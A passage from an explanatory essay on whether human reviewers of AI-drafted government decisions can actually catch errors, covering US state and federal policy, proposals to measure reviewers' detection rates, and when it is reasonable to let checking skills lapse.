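US rules mostly concern whether a reviewer exists. Spatola describes Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana building frameworks from inventories of AI systems, impact assessments, central governance and human review. He welcomes these frameworks but says current policy tends to focus on whether a person can technically intervene, and seldom on whether that person is in a position to notice a problem. At the federal level, he reports a debate over whether the White House's national AI framework is too aspirational and too weak on accountability.

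A White House memo from April 2025 goes somewhat further for federal agencies, requiring them to ensure that people who operate high-impact AI have appropriate training and assessment. But an agency could meet that requirement with a short course and a quiz, without measuring how many errors staff catch on a busy day. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would instead set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Such evaluations could reduce how many errors reach a reviewer, but they wouldn't show whether the reviewer notices the rest.

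Lawmakers could close this gap without prescribing how offices should work. They could require an agency to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload, both before it starts using a system and every year afterward. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether people still detect failures after repeated exposure to the AI. Testing would cost money, and small agencies might need to share a set of planted errors, but an agency that can't afford to test its reviewers has little basis for assuring the public that they catch mistakes.

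### When is it reasonable to let a skill go?

Preserving every skill that AI replaces makes no sense. Most people who use calculators have become worse at long division, and few of them regret it. Practice also takes time that staff could spend on claimants or on learning something more useful.

It can make sense to let a checking skill lapse even when it still catches errors. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 decisions a year and makes 10 mistakes. If 2,000 hours of practice would raise the reviewers' detection rate from 30% to 80%, the office would spend 400 hours for each of the five extra mistakes it caught. That would be absurd if a typical mistake delayed a $50 payment by a week, but it could be well worth it if a mistake meant returning a child to a dangerous home.

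Calculators are an unusually easy case, though. They give the same answer every time, manufacturers can test them thoroughly, and a user who knows roughly what the total should be will notice a typing mistake. A language model can get one case right and a similar one wrong, and its abilities may change with an update. Losing a skill is much safer when something else will expose the AI's mistakes, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

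People also have to be able to recover the skill before its absence does too much harm. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite navigation became dependable, then brought it back in 2015 because of worries about attacks on GPS. It could do so because the method was in books and some people still knew it. A profession can let most of its members forget something if it keeps enough experts to teach the others, and if the work can wait while they learn. Appeals can wait for some months, although the delay harms claimants. A pilot whose autopilot fails has only minutes, which is too little time to relearn a skill.

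The same person may have some skills that are safe to lose and others that aren't. A Nevada referee can forget the section numbers of the unemployment law if a reliable legal database supplies them, since anyone can compare a citation with the published text. But referees still need to be able to judge whether a worker who walked out after a pay cut really resigned. If they lose that ability, they can't use a database to find out that the draft is wrong, and the claimant may be the only person left who knows about the error.
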